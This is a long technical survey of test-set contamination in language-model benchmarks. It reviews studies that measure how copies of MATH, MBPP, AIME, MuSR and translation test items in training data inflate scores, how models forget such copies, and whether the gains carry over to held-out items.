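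Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared solutions instead of problem statements. They searched for each benchmark's reference solutions in the code sections of two public datasets, the Pile and the Stack. For each solution, they scored pieces of training code by how many characters would have to change to produce it, and kept the 500 closest. They then scored these with Dolos, a plagiarism detector used by teachers that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. They took the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as seen only if it scored 100.

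| Dataset | MBPP solutions seen | HumanEval solutions seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| The Stack | 20.8% | 18.9% |

The creators of the Stack had already removed text that matched either benchmark, so these copies had survived a filter.

The threshold also strongly affects the count. With the same dataset and the same search, the share of HumanEval solutions with a match in the Stack rises from 18.9% at a score of 100 to 39.6% above 90 and 63.4% above 80. This range is as large as many of the differences between studies. The higher figures for Olmo 3 are not evidence that contamination has become worse since 2024, because Spiesberger and colleagues searched more text, looked at more matches per item, used other benchmarks and accepted more kinds of duplicate. Testing whether it has become worse would require running one method on both the old and the new data, which nobody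 has done.

### Must simple exercises have copies?

A figure near 100% is unsurprising for a benchmark like MBPP. Its exercises include filtering the even numbers from a list and sorting a dictionary by value, which people often do when learning to program. Before searching, Spiesberger and colleagues expected to find duplicates of MBPP because beginners can solve it.

Short programs can also match without copying. One MBPP exercise is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the reference solution compares the length of the list with that of the set of its elements. Riddell and colleagues found the same program in the Stack under the name "is_simple", where its input is a graph. Whoever wrote it was probably not thinking about lists of numbers. There are a limited number of sensible ways to write a function of three or four lines, and a corpus with millions of programs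 will contain most of them.

Removing every duplicate of MBPP from a training corpus would mean deleting a large part of all beginners' code, which would make the model worse. The "100% contaminated" result is therefore weak evidence that the Olmo team was careless. It does affect how to interpret an MBPP score, which measures how well a model writes common functions that were very probably in its training data.

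### Near copies of new contest problems

Testing models on questions that did not exist when they were trained might avoid the problem. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) does this with mathematics competitions, running the models within hours or days of each event. Two of the 2025 competitions were the AIME, an American exam for strong high-school students, and the HMMT, a harder tournament that universities organise, each with 30 problems.

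Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, questioned in February 2025 whether the AIME problems were new. He had expected small models to score close to zero, but they got 25% to 50% on the first of the year's two AIME exams. He then used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for similar problems. He apparently checked three questions and found a match for each, and wrote on X that he had stopped there because the pattern was clear.

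The three-out-of-three result was unrepresentative. Balunovic and colleagues used the same tool on both competitions and found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. They describe these as mostly easier problems that do not affect the overall results.

The closest match is for Problem 1, which asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. A question on Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the same problem with the first step already done. To finish, a solver has to notice that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. The bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70.

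The match for Problem 5 is much looser. The blog post *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) explains that the problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The main step is the test for divisibility by 11, which requires the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions to differ by a multiple of 11. Here the digits add up to 36, so both sums have to be 18. The Stack Exchange question that Balunovic and colleagues link to is about five-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 5 once. None of those numbers is divisible by 11, because the digits add up to 15, so the two sums must differ by an odd number, which can be at most 9. The forum question therefore can't give practice in the main step. By the definitions used here, it is another problem of the same kind and not a duplicate.

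The eight matches range from a duplicate to a loose similarity. Their presence on the web doesn't prove that any model trained on them, and a search tool can miss matches.

The matched copies could explain at most eight of a model's correct answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high setting, came out shortly before the exam and solved 26 of the 30 problems (86.7%). Even if copies explain its answers to all eight matched problems, it still solved 18 of the other 22. The smallest model that Balunovic and colleagues tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved six problems (20%), and all six could in principle be among the eight. But a weak model would solve easy problems first anyway, so such an overlap wouldn't show that it had seen copies.

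### Olympiad problems that were already known

Competition problems were sometimes repeated before language models existed. Rute (2025), in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, shared Papailiopoulos's post on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and asked whether a completely new competition problem is possible. Joseph Myers, who had helped to select the problems for the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), replied by describing how the organisers deal with repeated problems.

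The selection committee tries to remove any problem that is already known, is too close to a known one, or becomes trivial with a known result. In 2019 it rejected some because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. The jury may then reject more, but Myers named three problems that were used and later turned out to be already known: Problem 3 of 2004, Problem 6 of 2007 and Problem 3 of 2018. People also invent the same problem independently. For the 1994 olympiad, Armenia and Australia each submitted one half of the same "if and only if" statement, and the committee combined them into one problem.

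Another participant, Alex Meiburg, added Problem 5 of 1983, which asks whether one can choose 1,983 different positive integers up to 100,000 so that no three are evenly spaced. According to Meiburg, published papers contained enough to answer this by 1936. The problem is quick to solve for anyone who knows to take the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. If one of these numbers, y, is halfway between two others, x and z, then x + z = 2y. The digits of 2y are all 0 or 2, so x and z must have the same digit in every place and are therefore equal. There are 2,047 such positive integers with up to 11 base-3 digits, and the largest is 88,573.

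If experts with months to check can miss a known problem, a benchmark author working alone will miss more.

### Is solving a near copy still generalisation?

Papailiopoulos worried that reinforcement learning might improve a model's recall of its training data along with its mathematical skill, and that scores would not distinguish the two effects. He did not claim that the AIME results were worthless, and said he had some sympathy for the view that a model which solves a problem after training on a near copy may still be generalising.

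Myers went further in defending the models. He argued in Rute's thread that much of problem solving is spotting similarities to ideas one has seen before and working out how to combine them, and that some similarity to earlier problems is unavoidable, especially at the level of the AIME. He also pointed out that a human contestant who happens to know a solution can write it down and receive full marks, so a model that does the same with a text that was public at the time has no unfair advantage.

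This is a good argument about the rules of a contest but a weaker one about what a score measures, because people and models differ in how often they have seen the problem. Myers says that if the committee and jury failed to recognise a problem, few if any contestants are likely to know it. A high human score is therefore good evidence of skill. A model may have trained on Quora, Stack Exchange and much of the mathematical literature, so the same score is weaker evidence that it could solve a problem with no precedent. The score may well be equally good evidence that the model is useful. As Myers notes, a system with no original ideas could still help mathematicians by pointing them to an obscure paper with the result they need.

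Whether a solved near copy counts as generalisation also depends on how near it is. For AIME Problem 1, a model that had memorised the Quora page would only need to convert two numbers from base b, but for Problem 5 it would still have to work out nearly all of the solution. o3-mini answered Problem 5 correctly in three of four attempts, and *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME* examines the failed attempt, which gives some direct evidence that the model worked through the problem. It correctly found that the two groups of digits must each add up to 18, but three of the eight sets it then listed add up to 17. A model reciting a stored solution would be unlikely to make that mistake.

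Myers suggested larger benchmarks as a partial remedy, since lucky matches to known problems would average out over a larger set. This would make scores less erratic and comparisons between models fairer, but it would not lower the share of problems that have copies. If a quarter of all AIME-style problems have a near copy online, about 750 of the problems in a 3,000-problem test will have one.

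## How much does training on exact copies of a test raise the score?

A copy of a test item can raise a model's score only if the model stores something from it and then uses this to answer. In 2022, Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz called these two steps memorisation and exploitation. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Magar and Schwartz found more exploitation in larger models and with more copies. Memorisation doesn't always lead to exploitation. After training on a problem, a model may give the problem's text a higher probability and still get the answer wrong.

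Measuring how much exact copies raise the score requires a controlled experiment, because test items with copies in the corpus may be easier than those without. Several research teams have therefore added copies of test items to the training data themselves.

### Copies of MATH in small models

Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test items and a written solution for each. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total stayed at 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that roughly this ratio, often called the Chinchilla ratio after their model, makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

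Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

The researchers then made two altered versions of the test problems. They changed only the wording in one, and only the numbers, and therefore the answers, in the other. Even after training on 316 copies, no model solved more than 0.04% of either version, or 2 problems in 5,000. The models could produce a solution only when given the exact text of its problem.

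This is good evidence that the gains came from recall, but the clean models also scored about zero. They were too weak to solve competition problems, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would also learn some mathematics from the copies.

The study also found that EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source tool, accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions. Its developers fixed the error in August 2025, but earlier MATH scores that relied on this check may be too low.

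### How large a dose is 100 copies?

The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens. The 344-million-parameter model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy was 0.02% of its training data and 100 copies were 2%. The 34-million-parameter model trained on 680 million tokens, so 100 copies were 21% of its training data. The largest number of copies, 3,162, fits only into the largest model's training data, where it would make up almost two-thirds of the text.

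Developers of large models use far more data. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, one copy of the test set would be about 5 parts in 100 million. Making the test set 2% of the corpus would take more than 400,000 copies, far more than could plausibly get in by accident.

However, the threshold could be much lower than 2% for larger models, because they memorise more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the amount of copied text relative to the corpus may be what matters, but they leave the question to future work.

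### What "below the irreducible error" means

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the reference solutions. This is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For each number of copies R, they fitted the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

C is the computing power used in training, approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. The second term shrinks as C grows, at a rate that depends on α. E, the irreducible error, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The estimate of E was 3.594 with no copies of the test and 0.0347 with 316. These correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of e^(−3.594), or 2.7%, and e^(−0.0347), or 96.6%.

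Almost all the models that trained on even a single copy of the test had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if the formula holds at any scale, training on one copy can lower the loss more than infinite computing power could without it.

This conclusion is about the probability of 5,000 particular texts. There are many ways to write a correct solution, so a model that has not seen the one in MATH can't predict its exact wording, and some loss always remains. Training on a copy removes this uncertainty but doesn't necessarily help the model solve the problem. The models trained on one copy still solved almost none of the problems, which in Magar and Schwartz's terms is memorisation without exploitation.

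The effect of one copy may not be entirely memorisation, because a model can also learn from the test set what MATH solutions look like in general. Finetuning the clean models on MATH's separate training problems also lowered their test loss.

The estimate of 3.594 is also uncertain. It comes from fitting three numbers to five models, whose computing budgets differ by a factor of about 100. It implies that a clean model of any size would typically give the correct next token a probability below 3%. This seems much too low, since far larger models routinely solve such problems.

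### Why temperature and length matter

A memorised solution is useful only if the model can reproduce enough of it. How hard this is depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it stays on the memorised text as long as each correct token ranks first. At temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it misses even a token with a probability of 99% once in a hundred times on average.

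Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At temperature 1, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies of the test fell by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. The drop was larger for longer solutions. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that longer solutions need more copies to reach the same score.

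Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with a second formula. They found that the loss at the t-th token of a solution was usually close to E + A·t^(−α), with new values for E, A and α. Later tokens are easier because more of the memorised text comes before them. Adding up the loss over T tokens gives the probability of reproducing the whole solution at temperature 1:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A/(1 − α))·(T^(1−α) − 1)).

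The formula allows three kinds of behaviour, shown here with invented values. The longest MATH solution has 1,949 tokens.

| Values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.01, A = 0 | 37% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| E = 0, A = 0.05, α = 0.5 | 41% | 15% | 1% |
| E = 0, A = 0.5, α = 1.5 | 41% | 39% | 38% |

In the first row, the risk of a mistake is the same at every token, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the solution. In the second row, the risk shrinks as the solution goes on, but too slowly for long solutions to be likely to succeed. In the third row, it shrinks so fast that a model which gets through the first part will almost certainly finish correctly. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the third pattern occurs at high contamination, and a higher temperature can stop a model from following it.

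High-temperature sampling is a less reliable test for contamination than their term "truth serum" suggests, because random mistakes can also spoil a solution that a model is working out rather than recalling. A large drop in score at temperature 1 would be suspicious only if clean models of similar ability dropped less, and the clean models here solved too few problems to provide that comparison.

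### Later training can erase the copies

Finetuning on MATH's training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss above that. On problems with changed numbers, however, finetuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, including contaminated ones. The contaminated models apparently improved at MATH problems in general while losing some of the solutions they had memorised. A developer who sees a contaminated model's test score fall after finetuning might therefore think the model has become worse, when the score has become a more accurate measure of its ability.

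More pretraining on fresh text can have the same effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models at up to 16 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, without adding more copies of the test. The extra text lowered test loss in lightly contaminated models and raised it in heavily contaminated ones.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied this forgetting in more detail. They used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. They divided the questions into groups, repeated each group a different number of times in the training data, and kept 10,000 questions out. These are the accuracies for models trained at the Chinchilla ratio:

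| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 to 16 points here, whereas 10 copies barely raised MATH scores. The difference probably comes from the type of test. On a multiple-choice test, a small increase in the probability of the right option can make it the model's top choice, but a model that has to write a solution must get many tokens right in a row.

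The gains shrank when the models trained on more text. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio, but at 15 times the ratio the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. To observe forgetting directly, Bordt and colleagues trained another model of this size and inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the ratio. The copied questions still had an advantage at three times the ratio, but it had disappeared by seven times, even for questions with 144 copies.

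This required fresh text. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the loss stayed lower on copied questions than on uncopied ones.

Bordt and colleagues found that a larger model also forgot. They took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued normal pretraining for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. No significant gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter version, and it needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget to the same degree.

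### Estimating what large models have forgotten

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, each step multiplies the parameters by (1 − γλ). What the model learned at step t₁ therefore has a weight at step t₂ of

w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁),

if the learning rate is constant. For example, if γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the weight falls to 1% after about 153,000 steps. (In real training the learning rate changes, so each step has its own factor.)

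This calculation leaves out the influence of early examples on the direction of later learning. But in all four settings that Bordt and colleagues tried, the models forgot faster than the formula predicts. They used the formula to estimate forgetting in training runs too expensive to repeat, and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the first 10%.

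Test copies near the end of pretraining, however, have little fresh text after them, and copies in post-training may have none. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results are not a reason to dismiss a case like the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

They also cite evidence, from two of the benchmarks in their own experiments, that some copies may still matter in practice. Meta compared Llama 3's results on test items that matched its training data with its results on items that didn't, and estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. This comparison was uncontrolled, however.

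### Larger models in translation

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a similar experiment with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They added translation test items to a pretraining corpus of 325 billion tokens, after removing items that the corpus already contained. Their measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. Their results for 13 language pairs, with the copies added after 90% of training, give these average gains:

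| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points | 14.6 points |

These gains came from copies that contained both the original sentence and its translation, in the format of the test. Copies of only the original or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects. For three languages that the researchers had left out of the corpus, including Yoruba and Wolof, even 100 copies barely changed the scores. The model apparently had to know something of the language already to benefit from a copy.

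The score also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When 100 copies of the test appeared early, the 8-billion-parameter model's German-to-English score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. The model trained without copies finished at 33.6.

Kocyigit and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues both found that more copies raise the score more, that larger models gain more when the amount of data is the same, and that the effect fades with further training. They also found that copies spread through training had a stronger final effect than copies concentrated in one part. This matters in practice because developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads out any copies.

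The forgetting results also suggest that the smaller translation model may have gained less than the larger one partly because it trained on much more text per parameter, which gave it more opportunity to forget the test. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla ratio for the smaller model but only twice the ratio for the larger one. If this explanation is right, the effect of contamination may grow more slowly than the table suggests when a developer increases the data along with the model.

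### LeakScale: the same task with and without exposure

The newest of these experiments starts from finished models. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks that each depend on an arbitrary fact. One Python task is to keep the records whose value is at least some threshold, which can be 3, 5, 7 or 9. An invented registry links a code in the task to the right threshold. The task gives no other clue, so a model that has not seen the registry has a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

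Half of the tasks were database queries and half were in Python. For each type and each of two models, Singh trained one adapter on the facts for half of the tasks and another on the facts for the other half, eight adapters in all. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a model without changing the original ones. Singh then tested both adapters in each pair on every task of that type and subtracted the accuracy without exposure to a task's facts from the accuracy with it. Each task was tested both ways, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

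| Model | Type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four gains are clearly above zero, but they are small given that each fact appeared 64 times in training. If a model either recalls a fact or guesses at random, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/4, where r is the share of facts it recalls. On this assumption, the exposed models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the facts. The gains are probably this small partly because Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of their full strength.

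The gains were still between 3.2 and 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and between 2.8 and 5.6 when the names of the tables or data fields changed. Rewording removed the whole gain on MATH, but the reworded LeakScale tasks kept the same code and choices, so the model still had the cue it needed to recall a short fact. In MATH, the cue was the wording of the problem itself, and the model had to recall a whole solution. The LeakScale models were also at least 20 times larger.

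Singh notes that the study trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each setting, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Singh also notes that the study measures deliberate exposure after pretraining, which may have different effects from copies scattered through web text.

Because LeakScale uses arbitrary facts, a model cannot work out the right threshold by reasoning, and any gain must come from exposure. The main limitation of this design is that most benchmark problems can be solved by reasoning, and the effect of a copy on those problems depends on what the model could already do. A model that solves 90% of a test without help can gain at most 10 points from copies. A model that can nearly solve a problem might need only a small hint from the copy, and LeakScale cannot measure that effect.

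## Do gains from copied items spread to the rest of the benchmark, or further?

A developer who finds test items in the training data can recompute the score without them. The new score is clean only if training on the copied items did not also improve the model's performance on the others. To test whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark, then tested the model on both halves.

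They also tested it on a control benchmark, a second benchmark meant to measure the same skill. The three scores together suggest what the model learned:

| Copied half | Held-out half | Control | What the model probably learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The copied items |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | How to solve this benchmark's kind of item |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Something more general about the skill |

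The pattern in the second row is shallow generalisation. Identifying it requires a control test on which the model could have improved, and good controls are hard to find. The researchers' control for the MuSR murder mysteries was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries to solve. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for the ZebraLogic puzzles and HumanEval for MBPP.

### How they made the copies

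The training material was either exact copies of test items or semantic duplicates written by language models. Each MuSR mystery has two suspects and comes from a tree of facts about them. For the semantic duplicates, GPT-4 wrote new stories from the original tree, from a tree with one branch changed, or from a tree with every branch about the innocent suspect changed. The murderer and the reasoning needed to identify them stayed the same.

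For ZebraLogic, the researchers reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five rewordings of each exercise and five different Python solutions, with a comment above each line.

Olmo 3 Instruct does not normally write out long reasoning before it answers, so Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote step-by-step solutions for the training items. The researchers trained an adapter on these solutions for 6 to 10 epochs (passes through the data) and sampled eight answers to each test item.

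| Benchmark | Training material | Copied half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No finetuning | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | New story, same tree | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| | One branch changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| | Several branches changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
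| ZebraLogic | No finetuning | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | Shuffled, new categories | 36.0% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| | Shuffled, reworded | 38.0% | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| | All three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | No finetuning | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
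| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The researchers report one starting score for both halves.)

### Three benchmarks, three patterns

The MuSR results fit shallow generalisation. Scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, exact and semantic duplicates worked equally well, and scores on the control, TrueDetective, stayed flat. But TrueDetective is a poor control for this model, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it before finetuning and random guessing would give about 24%. If the stories are too hard for the model, its score could stay flat even after it became somewhat better at solving mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and call the flat controls only weak evidence against wider gains.

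On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised scores by 11.5 points on the copied half and 6.5 on the held-out half. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and the version with all three changes lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that the combined changes moved the puzzles and the teacher's solutions too far from the form of the test. ZebraLogic is also the benchmark whose puzzles appear verbatim in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so the model had probably already trained on many of the "held-out" puzzles.

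The MBPP results do not fit shallow generalisation. Exact duplicates raised scores on the copied half by 16.6 points and on the held-out half by only 2.4, which looks like recall. Semantic duplicates raised scores on the held-out half by 7.2 points and on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7, so the control gained more than the benchmark the researchers had copied. One possible reason is that several commented solutions to each exercise make good general training in Python, but the experiment did not test this.

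The gain on held-out MBPP items is also less certain than the gain on HumanEval. Each half has about 210 exercises, which gives each score a standard error of 3.4 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.4²), or 4.8 points, so the 7.2-point gain would be only 1.5 standard errors, compared with about 2.2 for HumanEval. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the model answered the same exercises before and after finetuning, but the table alone is not enough to establish that semantic duplicates helped with held-out MBPP items.

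So MuSR is the only one of the three benchmarks where semantic duplicates produced the full pattern, and its control was close to chance.

### Did the copies help, or the practice?

The copied half of MuSR gained no more than the held-out half, so the model seems to have learned how to solve MuSR mysteries in general rather than the answers to particular ones. It may have learned to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, which are branches of the reasoning tree behind every story.

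For a held-out mystery, the training texts were other examples of the same task rather than duplicates, much like the training problems that MBPP provides. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on 125 mysteries can raise a MuSR score by 20 points, but weaker evidence that semantic duplication causes the gain.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication is responsible, because finetuning on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's training data did not help. For MuSR, however, none of these texts resembled the puzzles, and for ZebraLogic the closest non-duplicates were mostly much easier puzzles. These comparisons rule out the idea that any text on a related subject would help, but they do not show what would happen if the model trained on new MuSR-type mysteries that duplicated no test item. MuSR's own code can generate such mysteries, so this could be tested directly.

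The teacher's solutions probably account for part of the gain too. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on these mysteries, and Olmo 3 scored 86% to 87% after three epochs of training on its solutions. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached only 81% to 83%. In both cases the student ended up a little below its teacher, as one would expect if it was learning the teacher's method. Ordinary web copies of a test would not come with such solutions.

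### An earlier version of the experiment

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, had already split a benchmark in this way. They used GSM8K's test questions and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. They finetuned each model on 25,000 examples, most of them general instructions, and mixed in one half of the test, either as exact copies or as GPT-4's paraphrases. They included this half once or five times, and put the resulting shares at 2% and 10% of the data. The results for Llama 2 were:

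| Test material in the data | Copied half | Held-out half | Average of five other maths sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 5.6% | 27.2% |
| Exact copies, 2% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Exact copies, 10% | 94.1% | 15.7% | 26.1% |
| Paraphrases, 2% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 28.0% |
| Paraphrases, 10% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 24.7% |

Repeating the exact copies five times raised the score on the copied half from 27% to 94%, but the score on the held-out half fell slightly. The paraphrases raised both scores about equally, as the semantic duplicates of MuSR did. Exact repetition seems to favour recall of the copied items, while reworded material seems to teach the model more that it can use elsewhere. Phi-2 showed the same pattern.

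Tu and colleagues conclude that contamination raises scores only on data from the same distribution and does not improve general reasoning. Their results support this at the higher dose, where the average on the five other sets fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points across the two models. But at the lower dose, the average rose in all four cases, by between 0.8 and 6.7 points. Training on a small number of GSM8K questions apparently helped the models with other word problems. Both models started at about 5% on GSM8K, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer. The paper gives no error bars, because repeating the training would have cost too much.

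DICE is a detector for this kind of training. It finds the layer whose internal values differ most between a contaminated and a clean copy of a model, and trains a small classifier on that layer's values. On the half of GSM8K that the contaminated model had not been trained on, DICE reached an AUC of 99.9%, against 56.8% for Min-K% Prob. It works because it detects the effects of training on GSM8K-like questions, whether or not the particular question was among them. But by the paper's definition, a model trained only on GSM8K's official training problems would also count as contaminated. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

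### A realistic dose

Training only on copies of a test is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment in which copies made up a small part of the finetuning data. They had estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicated any given MBPP exercise, and they applied that rate to MuSR. They replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary examples in the finetuning set with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. Each mystery was duplicated at the estimated natural rate, but the duplicates of all 125 together made up 5% of the data.

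The researchers finetuned three base models (models without post-training) on this mixture. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on a clean set and on a set with four exact copies of each mystery instead. These are the scores after ten epochs:

| Model | Half | Before | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Copied | 49.9% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
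| | Held-out | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Copied | 55.4% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Held-out | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Copied | 55.5% | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Held-out | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Models trained with semantic duplicates scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than the clean models on held-out mysteries. All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.037, p < 0.001 and p = 0.009).

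The Olmo result is the weakest. After five epochs, the contaminated model scored 56.5% on held-out mysteries and the clean model 57.4%. The clean model then fell to 51.0%, which accounts for about half of the later change in the gap between them. Measured against the clean model's score at five epochs, the contaminated model's final gain was only 5 points. The Qwen models give better evidence because their clean versions improved over the same period. Qwen3 with semantic duplicates also improved slightly on TrueDetective, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

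All three models started near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning how to approach a long mystery at all, and a model that could already do this might gain less.

The amount of contamination in the experiment is also less realistic than it seems. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment measures what would happen if MuSR were as widely duplicated as a set of beginners' exercises, not how much contamination has raised any published MuSR score. The model also saw each duplicate ten times, and the finetuning came last, with no fresh text afterwards to make the model forget.

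The rate of 4 in 10,000 may be far too high even for MBPP. If it held for each of the 257 exercises in the search, and each training text duplicated only one exercise, about 10% of the texts would duplicate an MBPP exercise. That is hard to believe of a general training corpus, though the share would be lower if some texts duplicated several exercises. The researchers' other count, of duplicates per exercise, implies a rate at least 1,400 times lower. Nobody has tested whether duplication at that lower rate affects results on held-out items.

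### Why did the gains on MATH not spread?

In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models that had memorised the MATH test could not solve the same problems when the wording or numbers changed. Qwen3.5 scored 100% on the mysteries it had trained on as exact copies, but it also scored 75.0% on held-out mysteries, against 63.3% for the clean model. Memorising a test evidently does not prevent a model from learning something more general from it.

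The two studies differ in several ways that no experiment has varied one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that the models differed in ability beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters and solved almost no MATH problems without training on copies, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct is at least 20 times larger and already solved two-thirds of the mysteries. A model that can't follow the steps of a solution can still memorise its text, but it is unlikely to learn a method from it.

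The stage of training may also matter. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed the copies into general web text, while finetuning concentrates on answering questions of one type. Some evidence for this comes from their small models, which usually got better at predicting solutions to altered MATH problems after finetuning on the separate training problems.

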